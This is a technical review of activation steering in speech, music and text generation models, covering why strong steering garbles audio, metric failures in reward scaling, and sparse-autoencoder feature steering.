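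One condition, steering with a quality vector at α = 2, appeared to succeed. The team had built the vector from the 2,000 recordings with the best quality scores and the 2,000 with the worst. Steering with it gave the highest emotion score in the grid, 0.55, and a perfect reward of 1.000 for both genuineness and the blending of laughs and sighs.

The audio was unintelligible, with a WER of 103%, and its length was off by 13.8 seconds. The raw scores were also poor, at 1.31 out of 6 for genuineness and 1.97 out of 10 for blending. The rewards were perfect because the system converts raw scores into percentiles on a scale built from speech recordings, and that scale gave no sensible result for audio that wasn't speech.

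This explanation is incomplete, since percentiles preserve order and a low raw score should normally get a low percentile. The recordings behind the scale may have had low raw scores too. In one file of recordings from a single voice, the median raw genuineness was only 1.25. Whatever the cause, every condition with the quality vector received 1.000 on both rewards, including the one that pushed away from quality, so the rewards can't be measuring the effect of the push.

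WER and duration revealed the error, and steering studies should report both alongside any score for the attribute itself, because each can miss a failure that the other detects. At α = 0.5, the random vector produced clips of exactly the right length with almost no correct words. Conversely, a model might generate the correct words followed by ten seconds of humming, which a recogniser may not transcribe.

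### Emotion and quality point in opposite directions

The vectors also show a conflict between emotion and quality. At layer 20, the cosine between the emotion and quality vectors was −0.75. It was −0.954 in the vector used to predict the codec tokens, so pushing towards emotion there is almost the same as pushing away from quality. The vectors for voice qualities had a positive cosine with the quality vectors, 0.46 at layer 20.

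These figures also limit how specific an emotion vector can be. If 40 vectors of length 1 have an average cosine of −0.954 with one direction, their average cosine with each other must be about 0.91 or higher. So just before the model chooses its tokens, vectors for most pairs of emotions would shift its activations in nearly the same direction. Positive and negative cosines cancel in the average across all 97 emotion and voice-quality vectors, because it combines two groups that lean in opposite directions. That average is only 0.04, and Schuhmann concludes from it that the vectors are distinct.

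Part of the conflict may come from the choice of clips. For 32 of the 40 emotions, more than 1% of the corpus scores exactly zero, so the lowest 1% is not a well-defined group, and the quality ranking largely decides which of the tied clips enter it. The high-emotion group comes from a smaller pool, so its best 2,000 clips probably sound worse than the best 2,000 tied clips. Subtracting one group from the other would then put a quality difference into the emotion vector, which the selection was meant to prevent.

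To test whether the conflict caused the damage, the team used EmoSteer-TTS's projection for erasing an emotion to remove the quality component from the emotion vector. The speech was still unintelligible, with word error rates of 119%, 114% and 107% at α = −1, 1 and 2, so the quality component is not the only cause of the collapse. These three conditions don't show whether removing it helps at a strength that leaves the words intact.

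### A smaller push worked, until someone listened

The repeat experiment used strengths from 0.05 upwards at layer 20, with a matched random vector at each strength. It covered 12 emotions in two languages, with four samples each. At α = 0.10, the average emotion score rose from 0.435 to 0.584, while the random vector raised it by 0.014. WER fell from 16.6% to 11.5%. The original vectors therefore carried usable information about emotion, which the first grid could not have detected.

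Genuineness fell from 3.77 to 3.15 out of 6 and kept falling at higher steering strengths, whereas with random vectors it stayed between 3.64 and 4.18. The conflict between emotion and quality therefore affects the speech itself, even if the choice of clips exaggerates the cosine.

The trade-off may be avoidable, however. In a later test, steering towards emotion lowered genuineness by 0.86 points, and steering away from "emotional numbness" at the same time removed almost all of that loss.

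The team made steering at α = 0.10 the default in a demonstration server, then withdrew it after a listener described the voice as "more emotional, with strange artefacts, and the timbre off". Schuhmann doesn't report the number of clips or listeners or the test procedure, so this is only one person's impression. It is still a reason for caution, because WER and the emotion score had both improved at that strength. Those metrics can expose ruined output, but they can't establish that steered speech sounds good.

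### Why reading and steering come apart

Steering can fail even when a probe detects the attribute, because a probe needs only information that varies with the attribute, while steering needs a direction that later layers act on. Suppose an activation has two numbers that both rise with anger, but the later layers use only the first. A probe could read anger perfectly from the second number, but adding to that number would not change the output. *Representation Without Control* (2026), a study of language models, describes such information as present in the activations but not causally connected to the output.

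A difference in means is less prone to this problem because it would change both numbers in the example. This may be why steering with it changed the intonation in CSM, while steering with a probe's direction hardly did.

Steering can also fail because of when it is applied, even if a probe can read the attribute. *LOCUS* (2026) tested colour in Janus-Pro, a model that generates images token by token. A probe identified the colour of the finished object among ten options with 67.1% accuracy. Steering only the opening stretch of the sequence replaced the colour in the prompt in 26.7% of cases, no better than a random direction. The same direction worked almost every time when applied to the whole sequence. Timing can't explain the results in the speech grid, where steering acted on every frame.

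A steering direction may also overlap with something the model needs. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) tried to use steering to correct language models' errors on medical questions. For one type of error, 88% of the signal in the contrast also served the task, and erasing it made the answers less accurate. Across questions, the probe's confidence had almost no correlation with the effect of steering (−0.002).

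The voice-acting results show a similar mismatch between probe accuracy and steering effect at strengths that preserve speech. Probes predicted anger and elation about equally well, with an R² of 0.52 and 0.50, but steering raised the elation score by 0.311 and the anger score by only 0.088. Jealousy had the lowest R², 0.21, but steering raised its score by 0.070, nearly as much as anger's. These three examples are selected, and Schuhmann does not report a correlation across all 40 emotions.

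How well probes read an attribute is a somewhat better guide to steering when comparing broad groups of attributes. Measured in standard deviations, steering moved 17 attributes of delivery by 0.61 on average and the emotions by 0.38, which matches the order of the probe results. Schuhmann argues for a much larger gap between manner of speech and feeling, with an effect 18 times larger for manner, but that ratio compares the best single speaking style with the emotions in general, and the two scores use different scales. Steering moved three quality attributes by only 0.006, although probes had read both genuineness and blending better than emotion. The quality result rests on 30 comparisons, which could have missed a modest effect.

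In *CoCoEmo*, probe accuracy was a partial guide to which layers to steer, but that doesn't mean it can predict which attributes will respond.

### What the grid did not test

The first grid tested steering only towards emotions and general quality, not towards the 57 voice qualities, which the probes had predicted best. The R² of 0.82 and the ruined speech therefore come from different attributes. Later work on delivery filled part of this gap, but nobody has listened to the resulting audio.

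All the vectors in the grid also came from recordings of different sentences. The team had activations from 53,325 more clips, including 20,000 groups in which every clip has the same sentence, but did not try them in the grid. Contrasting clips within these groups would have removed differences in wording.

The team also has not trained probes on activations from the model's own speech, a test Schuhmann still listed as missing in September. If emotion is much harder to read from those activations, the gap between reading and steering comes partly from the difference between following a recording and speaking freely. If emotion is just as easy to read, the information is available during generation and the remaining problem is how to act on it.

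## Why does strong steering degrade the sound?

When the steering vector is large, a smaller share of the activation encodes the current word, the voice and the position in the sentence, and later layers receive combinations that never occurred in training. In autoregressive models the damage can also build up, because each steered frame becomes input for the next one. Experiments support this build-up fairly directly. The evidence suggests that two other causes researchers have proposed, incompatible codec tokens and steering vectors that also encode a speaker's voice, explain only part of the damage.

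### What a given strength does to an activation

Suppose an activation has length 10 and the steering vector is perpendicular to it, as a random vector with thousands of dimensions nearly would be. If α is a fraction of the activation's length, α = 0.5 adds a vector of length 5. The sum has length √(100 + 25) ≈ 11.2 and points about 27 degrees away from the original activation. Scaling it back to length 10 reduces the original content to 10/11.2 ≈ 0.89 of its former weight. In general, steering turns the activation by arctan α, and rescaling leaves the original content with 1/√(1 + α²) of its weight.

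| α | Turn | Weight of the original content | Weight of the steering vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6° | 0.995 | 0.10 |
| 0.3 | 17° | 0.96 | 0.29 |
| 0.5 | 27° | 0.89 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 45° | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 63° | 0.45 | 0.89 |

At α = 1, the steering vector has as much weight as everything the model has computed up to that layer, and at α = 2 it has twice as much.

The effect also depends on the angle between the steering vector and the activation. If they point the same way, steering only makes the activation longer, and rescaling undoes the change. LAION describes α = 1 as doubling the activation's length, which is true only when the two point the same way. When they are at right angles, the activation becomes 41% longer.

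Steering shrinks the original content even without renormalisation, because transformer layers usually rescale their input to a standard size before computing anything from it. CSM and S2, the speech models in *Steering intonational tunes in text-to-speech synthesis*, also rescale the main transformer's final activation before choosing any tokens, and the steering vector enters just before that step. Renormalising after adding the vector should therefore make little difference to the next component. In *Controlling Speaking Rate in Autoregressive TTS via Activation Steering*, Verdini, Asonitis and colleagues (2026) tested renormalising on every frame in three text-to-speech models, at a strength that ruined the speech, and it did not prevent the failures.

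### Inputs unlike any in training

Each layer is trained only on the activations that earlier layers produce, which cover a small part of what is possible. In the MOSS Voice-Acting model, an activation has 2,560 numbers, so its component along a random direction is typically 1/√2,560 of its length, or about 2%. Steering along that direction with α = 0.5 adds a vector half as long as the activation, which is 25 times the typical component. Later layers were not trained to process or ignore such an input, and whatever they compute from it is also added to the residual stream.

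Steering along a vector from a real contrast keeps the activations within their natural range at first, but a long enough push moves them outside it. The pushes that changed CSM's intonation, for example, were at least twice as long as the natural difference between its questions and statements.

For speech models, this explanation is still conjecture, since the experiments score the audio but don't measure how unusual the steered activations are. It also needs qualifying, because the later layers evidently tolerate a good deal of unfamiliar input. In Moshi, whose activations have 4,096 numbers, a push of 0.30 in a random direction is 19 times the activation's typical component in that direction. Yet the four random vectors in *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* hardly changed the word error rate.

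The loss of original content also doesn't explain the collapse in the voice-acting experiment. At α = 0.5, the original content should keep 89% of its weight, but a random vector at that strength still destroyed the speech.

Comparing a push's length with the activation's length may be a misleading way to judge how strong the push is. In many text models, a few numbers in each activation are far larger than the rest. Suppose an activation has length 1 and one of its numbers is 0.95. The other numbers together then have a length of only 0.31, so a push of length 0.5 is 1.6 times as long. If the voice-acting model's activations are similar, a push of half their length could swamp most of the useful information. LAION's report doesn't include the figures needed to check this.

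Steering can also damage the sound when few layers remain to process the change. LAION steered after all 36 layers of the main transformer, leaving only the small second transformer to process the result, and the WER at α = 1 was 115%, compared with 108% for steering at layer 20. However, the resulting tokens did return to the main transformer as input for the next frame.

### Errors that feed back

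At 12.5 frames a second, a ten-second clip has 125 frames. Suppose steering gives each frame an independent 0.2% chance of permanently corrupting the speech. Then 0.998¹²⁵ ≈ 78% of clips stay intact. At 2% per frame, only 8% do. A modest increase in α could therefore ruin most clips, even if the risk per frame rises smoothly. Real errors probably cluster in difficult passages, and a model may recover from some of them, so more clips should stay intact than this estimate suggests.

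Verdini and colleagues provide the best evidence that the effects of steering compound. They made a faster and a slower version of 500 recordings without changing the pitch, and ran them through Qwen3-TTS, MOSS-TTS and the language model of CosyVoice2. Their steering vector is the mean activation for fast speech minus the mean for slow speech. They steered a 17-word sentence towards slow speech on every frame by the full distance between the two means, using 50 new voices for Qwen3-TTS and 20 for each of the other models.

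The comparison method sets the activation's coordinate along the same vector to a fixed value on every frame, instead of adding a fixed amount to it.

| Model | WER, unsteered | WER, fixed push | WER, fixed coordinate | Speaker similarity, unsteered | Speaker similarity, fixed push | Never finished, fixed push |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-TTS | 6.6% | 86.1% | 8.6% | 0.71 | 0.10 | 92% |
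| MOSS-TTS | 13.5% | 40.6% | 9.1% | 0.84 | 0.53 | 25% |
| CosyVoice2 | 7.3% | 55.3% | 16.2% | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0% |

If the activation starts at its neutral value, both rules change the first frame by the same amount. They diverge once the model is conditioned on slow speech it has already generated. The fixed push adds the full gap again even if the activation has already moved towards slow speech, while the other rule adds only the remaining difference. The second rule avoided the damage while still slowing the speech by 28% to 41%.

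Verdini and colleagues also tracked the speaking rate of Qwen3-TTS through one very long sentence in ten voices. With a fixed push towards fast speech, the rate kept climbing to the end of the sentence, whereas with a fixed coordinate it levelled off within a few words. With a fixed push towards slow speech, the model failed after the first few words and never said the rest. One sentence is a small sample, but we would expect a constant push to have a growing effect if its effects feed back into later frames, and not if it distorts each frame separately.

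An experiment with text tests this feedback directly. In *Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon*, Wei, Cayley and colleagues (2026) had the language model Llama 3.2 3B endlessly continue its own output for an art installation based on a Joseph Conrad novella. They collected runs of ten passages, and another model judged each passage clean or degenerate. Degenerate passages included those that were incoherent, drifted from the story or sounded like a chatbot. The next passage was clean 82% of the time after ten clean passages, but only 28% of the time after ten degenerate ones.

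The next passages in this comparison had no steering, so the bad context was probably enough to keep the text bad. But the researchers sampled the contexts from ordinary runs instead of assigning them at random, so some runs may have been going wrong for another reason. A speech version could steer a model for two seconds, stop, and count how often the model recovers.

Results with the perception vector for interruptions are consistent with this account. Steering PersonaPlex very strongly with this vector for only three frames did no measurable harm to its answers, though nobody rated how they sounded.

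Strong steering can evidently damage the current frame directly, without feedback. When Vigneaux and Cole steered finished recordings, CSM's voice became rough even though the new tokens never went back into the main transformer.

Errors can accumulate in flow-matching models even though they don't feed finished frames back in, because each refinement step starts from the result of the previous one. In EmoSteer-TTS, which steers such models, speech could become unintelligible at a steering strength of α = 3.

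### Codec tokens that don't fit together

A speech model picks several codec tokens per frame, unlike a text model, where even an odd token is a real piece of a word. Strong steering might make the speech model choose a combination of tokens that never occurs in real recordings, which the decoder could then turn into noise. Of four explanations for its failed grid, LAION considers this one the most likely to prove decisive, but has not tested it.

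Vigneaux and Cole's token swaps are an indirect test. They exchanged some of the final word's tokens between their matched questions and statements.

| Tokens exchanged | WER, CSM | WER, S2 |
|---|---|---|
| none | 25.7% | 13.0% |
| the first token of each frame | 26.6% | 22.8% |
| all the other tokens | 32.8% | 19.4% |

The mismatched tokens still decoded to speech with most of the words intact. Some of the increase in word error rate (WER) may not come from the mismatch, since rerunning CSM's depth model with its original inputs raised the WER to 33.6%.

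The difference between the two models does fit the explanation. In S2's codec, the second codebook encodes the error left by the first, so swapping the first token makes that correction wrong. In CSM's codec, Mimi, the other codebooks encode the whole frame without relying on the first. Swapping the first token raised the WER by ten percentage points in S2 but by only one in CSM.

Mismatched tokens can therefore do some harm, but this test produced nothing like the collapse in the voice-acting grid. The test is mild, since the two recordings contain the same words in the same voice and the exchange affects only one word. Tokens from a heavily steered model may fit together much worse.

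Other results suggest that codecs are at most a contributing cause. Moshi also produces codec tokens, but steering it in random directions hardly affected its words. In LAION's grid, steering the vector from which the model predicts its codec tokens did the least damage to the words at α = 1. If fragile token combinations were the main problem, steering there should have been among the most damaging. Text models, symbolic music models and flow-matching models that generate spectrograms also deteriorate under strong steering, even though none of them produces codec tokens.

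### Speaker identity and recording quality in the vector

A vector from poorly matched recordings can carry a voice or a recording fault, which strong steering would exaggerate.

Yang and Hansen measured how much this matters for accent by building vectors with and without random changes to the reference voices. Speaker similarity was 0.84 before steering.

| Clips used for the vector | Speaker similarity, voices unaltered | Speaker similarity, voices altered |
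|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| 1,000 | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| 4,000 | 0.75 | 0.76 |

Altering the voices recovered 0.01 to 0.03 of a loss of 0.09 to 0.14. The WER stayed between 2.1% and 2.5% for all six vectors, with no clear pattern. Leakage from the speakers therefore made the cloned voice somewhat less accurate but apparently did not add word errors. The random changes may not have removed every trace of the speakers, so these results could underestimate the effect of leakage.

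The speaking-rate vector is a stricter test because its fast and slow examples are versions of the same recordings. The speaker, wording and microphone are identical in both, so their contributions should cancel. Yet steering one gap towards slow speech lowered speaker similarity in Qwen3-TTS from 0.71 to 0.10. Time-stretching can leave artefacts that differ between fast and slow speech, but a vector can evidently destroy a speaker's voice without containing another person's.

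Recording quality has been tested less thoroughly as a possible cause. In LAION's grid, the emotion vectors still ruined the speech after their quality component was removed. Random vectors, which carry neither quality nor identity, also ruined it, so the vector's content made little difference at those strengths.

The vector's direction matters more at lower strengths. In Moshi, the emotion vectors garbled more words than random vectors of the same norm, and the cause is unclear. Longer speech may be one cause, since added or repeated words count as errors, and the happiness vector increased the average duration of voiced sound from 2.0 to 3.0 seconds. But extra duration alone can't explain the differences between emotions, because surprise had the highest word error rate with only 2.5 seconds of voiced sound, while sadness had a lower rate with 3.6 seconds.

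### Vectors from recordings, used in free speech

LAION suggests two further explanations. It computed the vectors from activations averaged over the end of each recording, and such an average may not resemble the model's state in any single frame. It also computed them while the model was being fed recordings, so they may not suit a model that is generating its own tokens.

Speech did not collapse in the speaking-rate study, although Verdini and colleagues also computed their vectors while the models followed recordings and then applied them to free speech. They tested the vectors on 1,088 new sentences from a public benchmark. In MOSS-TTS, which has 36 layers like LAION's model, a push of a third of a gap slowed speech to 0.76 times its normal rate, and half a gap sped it up to 1.33 times. The WER was 5.3% for the slower speech and 7.5% for the faster speech, compared with 7.0% without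 steering.

LAION's own vectors, which still came from recordings, later raised the emotion scores at α = 0.10, so the mismatch cannot be the main reason for the collapse at higher strengths. Doubling the strength also changed the speaker in Yang and Hansen's work, even though they computed their vectors from speech that the model had generated freely.

A mismatch could still make a vector weaker or less precise. Braun computed vectors in a text model from seven types of prompt. The vectors pointed in noticeably different directions but worked about equally well on average. For speech, a direct test would be to compute one vector from recordings and another from free generation in the same model, scale both to the same length, and compare their effects.

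### The doses side by side

The studies mainly measure strength either as a fraction of the activation's length or in multiples of the gap. The table keeps these units separate because converting between them requires the lengths of both the gap and the activations, which the studies generally don't report. The angles are calculated assuming that the vector is perpendicular to the activation.

The row for text comes from Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025), in *Beyond Multiple Choice*, who steered the summaries written by 13 language models.

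| Study and attribute | Unit | Strength that worked | Strength that did damage | Kind of damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels*, emotion | share of length | 0.30, 0.22 and 0.07 at layers 0, 8 and 24 (17°, 12° and 4°) | above 0.30 at layer 0 | words worsen faster than the emotion improves |
| LAION, emotion | share of length | 0.10 (6°), in the later repeat | 0.5 (27°) | unintelligible speech, even with random vectors |
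| Verdini and colleagues, speaking rate | gaps | 0.3 to 0.7 | 1, towards slow | garbled speech, lost voice, no ending |
| Yang and Hansen, accent | gaps | 1 | 2 | different speaker, sometimes no ending |
| Facchiano and colleagues, tempo and brightness | gaps | 1.25 | above 1.5 | music drifts from the target |
| Vigneaux and Cole, intonation | gaps | 1.5 to 2.5 | 4, with another vector | rough voice |
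| Wang and colleagues, emotion | gaps | up to 4.5 | above 4.5 | some words harder to understand |
| Chang and colleagues, interruptions | gaps | 5.5, fading over three frames | longer spans | fewer correct answers |
| Braun and colleagues, sentiment in text | gaps | up to 1.5 | above 2 | invented facts, then repeated words |
| Xie and colleagues, emotion | vector of length 1 across the whole reference recording | 2 | 3 | sometimes unintelligible speech |
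| *EmoShift*, emotion | multiple of a trained change | 1 to 3 | 4 | emotion recognition collapses |

Steering by the same number of gaps can have very different effects. Yang and Hansen steered the 0.6-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-TTS near the middle of its layer stack, and one gap removed a Mandarin accent while leaving the words intact. Verdini and colleagues also steered this model near the middle, but one gap towards slow speech prevented 92% of the sentences from ending. This may be partly because their rate vector came from an extreme contrast between speech sped up to as much as twice its normal speed and speech slowed to as little as 0.55 times. When they used naturally fast and slow speech instead, the gap was only a sixth as long, and they needed three to six times as many gaps for the same effect.

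The Moshi and voice-acting experiments measure steering strength in the same unit. The smallest strength in LAION's original grid, 0.5, was 1.7 times the largest push in Moshi and seven times the push at layer 24, the only push in the second half of Moshi's layers. The push at layer 0 may also shrink relative to the activation as later layers add to the residual stream. If the activation were four times as long by layer 24, a push of 0.30 at layer 0 would amount to 7.5% of it.

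Random vectors had different effects in the two experiments, which supports Schuhmann's conclusion that the steering in LAION's grid was too strong. But the two models differ in too many ways for these results to establish a general safety limit between 0.3 and 0.5.

### Is sound more fragile than text?

Strong steering also degrades text. Braun and colleagues tested summarization in models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters at steering strengths between −5 and 5, usually on 250 articles per setting. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, steering for sentiment preserved the quality of the summaries at strengths between −1.5 and 1.5, but steering for toxicity reduced it at strengths above 1.

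Above a strength of about 2, the models added made-up details that suited the steering direction, such as good news in a summary steered to be positive. At higher strengths, they repeated words associated with that direction. Larger models could be steered more strongly before their output degraded. Similarly, the smaller Qwen3-TTS model failed to stop more often than the larger one.

LAION calls a strength of 0.5 small by the standards of text steering, but that comparison mixes units. Text studies often multiply the unscaled difference in means, so 0.5 adds half of that difference, which is a small change. In LAION's units, 0.5 adds a vector half as long as the activation, which is a large one. Measured in multiples of the difference in means, the limit for text falls within the range for audio, so these studies offer no good evidence that speech models degrade at lower strengths than text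 models.

Speech has more chances to go wrong than text because it takes more steps to generate. Ten seconds of spoken English contain about 35 text tokens but 125 audio frames. If each step had a 2% chance of going wrong, 49% of the texts would stay intact, compared with 8% of the audio clips. The real risk per step may differ between text and speech, and nobody has measured it for either.

Faults are also easier to notice in speech than in text. A text-to-speech model has a script, so every departure from it is an error, whereas a summary can take many forms, and a reader who hasn't seen the original article may not recognise an invented fact. Wei and colleagues found that a judge flagged 65% of passages as degenerate with ordinary steering and 50% without it, but some of the flagged passages read well, including one in which the story had moved to a planet with twin moons. The nearest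 equivalent in speech is a clear, fluent voice that belongs to the wrong person, which can happen with the accent vector at double strength and which a listener would need the reference recording to notice.

Moshi allows a fairer comparison because its text and audio depend on the same steered activations. In free dialogue, the surprise vector more than tripled the WER, which here compares Moshi's speech with the text it wrote. This suggests that the audio followed the text less closely, which could mean that the sound degrades first. But Kuli didn't score the text for fluency, and a speech recogniser may make more mistakes on surprised voices. Scoring both outputs over a range of steering strengths would show which one degrades first.

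## Do narrower interventions damage the sound less?

Narrow steering has preserved text quality better than ordinary steering, but the evidence for speech is mixed. In the closest speech comparison, steering six selected features produced slightly more emotion than steering with one global vector and did about as much damage. Strong narrow steering can also ruin the words.

A difference in means can pick up accidental differences in voice or recording quality, so steering with only the part that carries the attribute should disturb the sound less. Researchers can build the vector from selected frames, as Xie and colleagues do with 200 frames. They can also steer for only a few frames, as with the perception vector for interruptions, or at only a few layers, as in the music model Ace-Step. Or they can steer only part of one layer's computation, such as a few features, neurons or attention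 heads.

### How a sparse autoencoder splits an activation

A sparse autoencoder learns thousands of directions from unlabelled activations, and researchers work out afterwards what each one represents. Its encoder turns an activation x into a long list of feature values z, keeps the largest few and sets the rest to zero. Its decoder then rebuilds the activation from the features that remain:

x ≈ b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …

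Here b is a fixed offset, and each feature has its own direction d. Training makes the sum match x as closely as possible. Because only a few features can be active at once, each one tends to specialise in something that recurs in the data, such as laughter or the sound /k/.

Suppose each activation had two numbers, b was zero, and the autoencoder had learned three features with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). It could express the activation (2.8, 2.4) as 1 unit of the first feature and 3 units of the third. Turning the third feature up from 3 to 5 changes the activation to (4, 4).

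Raising a feature by α adds αd to the activation, where d is the feature's vector. For example, if d is (0.6, 0.8), raising the feature by 2 adds (1.2, 1.6). Feature steering is therefore ordinary activation steering with a different vector. Even if that vector represents something narrow, it moves the activation as far as any other vector of the same length.

Feature steering can also change more than the chosen feature. If the code replaces the activation with the decoder's output, it discards whatever the autoencoder failed to reconstruct. Adding αd to the original activation avoids this loss.

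### Laughter, gender and speaking rate in CosyVoice3

In *Interpreting and Steering a Text-to-Speech Language Model with Sparse Autoencoders*, Koriagin, Aparin and colleagues (2026) studied the language model of CosyVoice3, a later version of CosyVoice2. Their autoencoder splits each activation of 896 numbers into 16,384 features, of which about 50 are active at a time.

To label a feature, they collected the moments when it was most active and gave the surrounding text or one-second audio clips to Google's Gemini model. The labels include the phoneme /k/, the spoken ending "-ing", laughter, stuttering and the word "British" in descriptions of a speaker's accent. They then tested whether Gemini could use the label alone to distinguish further examples of the feature from unrelated ones. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.92 for text features, 0.65 for audio features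 and 0.56 for features active on both. Many of the audio labels are therefore rough descriptions at best, and the test was not independent because Gemini had also written the labels.

The researchers steered three features at layer 20, on every speech token, with ten texts in each of 40 voices.

| Feature | Measure | Pushed down | Unsteered | Pushed up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laughter | probability of laughter | – | 0.015 | 0.791 (α = 60) |
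| Speaker gender | probability of a male voice | 0.944 (α = −50) | 0.629 | 0.063 (α = 50) |
| Speech rate | seconds of voiced sound | 10.57 (α = −50) | 3.96 | 2.75 (α = 50) |

Here α multiplies each feature's own activation scale, so these are probably very large interventions. Koriagin and colleagues did not steer the phoneme features or accent.

The study reports that steering preserved the spoken content, but it gives no word error rate (WER). This matters most for the slowest speech, which lasted 2.7 times as long as normal. It could be the same sentence spoken slowly, or it could contain repeated or garbled words. Similarly, a clip with a high laughter score might contain little besides laughter. The study also doesn't compare single features with a global vector, so it shows that single features can control speech, but not that they damage it less.

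The method replaces each steered activation with the autoencoder's reconstruction. At layer 20, the reconstruction captures 82% of the variation in the activations, the lowest share of any layer tested, and it is less accurate for speech than for text. Any damage to the sound could therefore come partly from the missing 18%, not only from steering the feature. Generating speech through the autoencoder without changing any features would show how much damage the reconstruction causes by itself.

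### Six features against one emotion vector

Du, Shi and colleagues (2026) compare narrow and global steering in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Emotion Control in Text-to-Speech*. They trained an autoencoder with 4,096 features on layer 16 of IndexTTS2's language model, using 56,000 generated clips, one for each combination of 400 sentences, 20 voices and seven emotional styles, including neutral.

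To find features for an emotion, they compared emotional and neutral clips with the same text and voice. They scored each feature by the share of emotional clips in which it was active at least once, minus the same share for neutral clips, and chose the six highest-scoring features for each emotion. All six anger features scored 1, so each was active in every angry clip and in no neutral clip.

The results suggest that emotion is spread over several features, and that a single feature controls only part of how an emotion sounds. Turning up one feature moved speech steadily towards happiness, but anger and sadness responded better to three or six features. In one test, a single feature raised the average pitch from 168 to 191 Hz and made the voice louder, without measurably changing the duration of the speech.

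The need for about six features is partly a result of the dictionary size Du and colleagues chose. When they trained a larger autoencoder, with 10,240 features, it spread the emotions across more features, which were harder to interpret.

The features selected for anger, happiness and sadness did not overlap, but different features can still have similar directions, and the paper does not report the cosines between them. The lack of overlap therefore does not show that this method avoids the problem in Moshi, where the vectors for anger and happiness pointed in nearly the same direction.

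The comparison used 100 pairs of text and voice for each emotion. The global vector was the usual difference in means. The table shows the results for adding an emotion to neutral speech and for removing it from emotional speech. The first measure is the similarity between the output's emotion2vec embedding and the average embedding of real recordings. For adding an emotion, these are recordings of the target emotion, and for removing one, they are recordings of neutral speech.

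| Task | Similarity, global | Similarity, six features | WER, global | WER, six features | Speaker similarity, global | Speaker similarity, six features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add anger | 0.910 | 0.912 | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.552 | 0.569 |
| Add happiness | 0.879 | 0.885 | 4.0% | 2.2% | 0.495 | 0.515 |
| Add sadness | 0.876 | 0.880 | 1.9% | 1.5% | 0.516 | 0.481 |
| Remove anger | 0.915 | 0.939 | 2.6% | 2.8% | 0.392 | 0.374 |
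| Remove happiness | 0.920 | 0.924 | 1.5% | 2.3% | 0.379 | 0.301 |
| Remove sadness | 0.933 | 0.941 | 1.6% | 0.8% | 0.436 | 0.441 |

The six features gave a slightly higher emotion score than the global vector in all six tasks. WER and speaker similarity were each better in three tasks and worse in three. Averaged over all six, WER was 1.7% with the features and 2.0% with the global vector, and speaker similarity was 0.447 and 0.462. The largest gain in WER, 1.8 percentage points for adding happiness, is only roughly 11 words out of 600 if the test sentences have about six words each, like the prompts printed in the paper.

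Twenty listeners rated the emotion at 3.22 out of 5 with the selected features, 3.10 with the global vector and 1.82 with six random features. Their naturalness ratings were 3.49, 3.38 and 3.22, in the same order. The choice of features clearly mattered, but the differences between the selected features and the global vector are too small to interpret without the spread of the ratings, which the paper does not give.

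The main evidence that narrower interventions do less damage is a test with strong steering, in which the features gave a WER of 0.57% and the global vector gave 2.86%. The global vector caused up to 15% of the words in a clip to go missing, while the features caused no missing words. But Du and colleagues do not report how emotional the speech was in this test or how long the two vectors were, so the feature vector might have had a weaker effect. Its WER of 0.57% is lower than in five of the six tasks in the table, where the steering was supposedly milder, so the strong test probably also used different sentences.

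These results support the paper's summary that feature steering is comparable to global steering or better. They are weaker evidence that feature steering generally protects the sound. The same approach moved speech towards anger in a second model, LLaSA, but the researchers did not repeat the comparison there.

### Which music features can be steered?

Singh, Cherep and Maes (2025) trained autoencoders on two sizes of MusicGen in *Discovering and Steering Interpretable Concepts in Large Generative Music Models*. They discarded features that were active in fewer than 1% or more than 25% of tracks, which left 4,697 features. Some match familiar categories, such as taiko drums, baroque harpsichord and rock guitar solos, and others match sounds without a standard name, such as assorted electronic beeps.

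They then tested 1,071 features in the large model with the prompt "Simple melody". They added each feature's direction to the residual stream at the highest strength that feature had reached in real music. Steering counted as successful if it made the generated clip more similar, by CLAP embedding, to the ten clips that activated the feature most.

This worked for 25% of the features overall, and for 15% to 35% depending on the layer and the autoencoder. That rate is low, because any increase counted as a success, so random changes to the music should have moved about half the clips closer to their target. Most of the steering instead moved the music away from the feature's own examples, perhaps because it was strong enough to make the result sound less like music of any kind.

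Steering had an audible effect in a listening test that used only features from the 50 that had responded best to steering. Ten listeners each heard ten sets of clips and chose the clip in each set that best matched an example of the target sound. They chose the clip steered with the feature 66 times out of 100, the unsteered clip 17 times, and a clip steered with a random vector of the same length 17 times. The study did not measure sound quality, so it does not show whether feature steering does less damage.

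### Steering inside the codec

Feature steering can also act on the codec instead of the generator. In *Towards Interpretable Framework for Neural Audio Codecs via Sparse Autoencoders*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) encoded real recordings with five codecs, including Mimi and the codec of Qwen3-TTS, changed features in the compressed sound, and decoded the result. This process uses no language model and does not feed each frame into the next, so errors cannot build up as they do during autoregressive generation.

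For each pair of traits, such as female and male, the intervention uses 30 features that were more often active for one group and 30 that were more often active for the other. In every frame, it sets active features of the target group to α and active features of the original group to −α. Even α = 0 changes the sound, because it switches the selected features off.

Gender was the easiest trait to change. In all five codecs, switching the features off alone sharply lowered a classifier's probability that a female voice was female. In the other direction, the probability rose close to 1 at α = 20 in Mimi, SpeechTokenizer and the Qwen codec, but the other two responded less. Making older voices sound younger worked in every codec, but making young voices sound older was less reliable. Accent changes also varied, and a larger α sometimes weakened them. Random features in Mimi had smaller effects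 on all three traits.

Wang and colleagues measured the damage from changing a voice's gender and from switching between American and British accents. WER generally rose and predicted quality fell compared with speech that had passed through the autoencoder with its features unchanged. This comparison excludes the reconstruction loss that complicates the CosyVoice3 results, so the damage comes from changing the features. Mimi preserved the speech better than some of the other codecs. In one comparison, it changed the perceived gender about as much as the Qwen codec did, but with a lower WER and better predicted quality.

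The selected features therefore carry some information about words and sound quality as well as the speaker. The method may also give the decoder unfamiliar inputs, because the changed values no longer have to match any combination of codebook entries. Either way, narrow steering can damage speech even without feedback between frames. A strong enough change to just 100 features also stopped the recogniser Whisper from transcribing speech.

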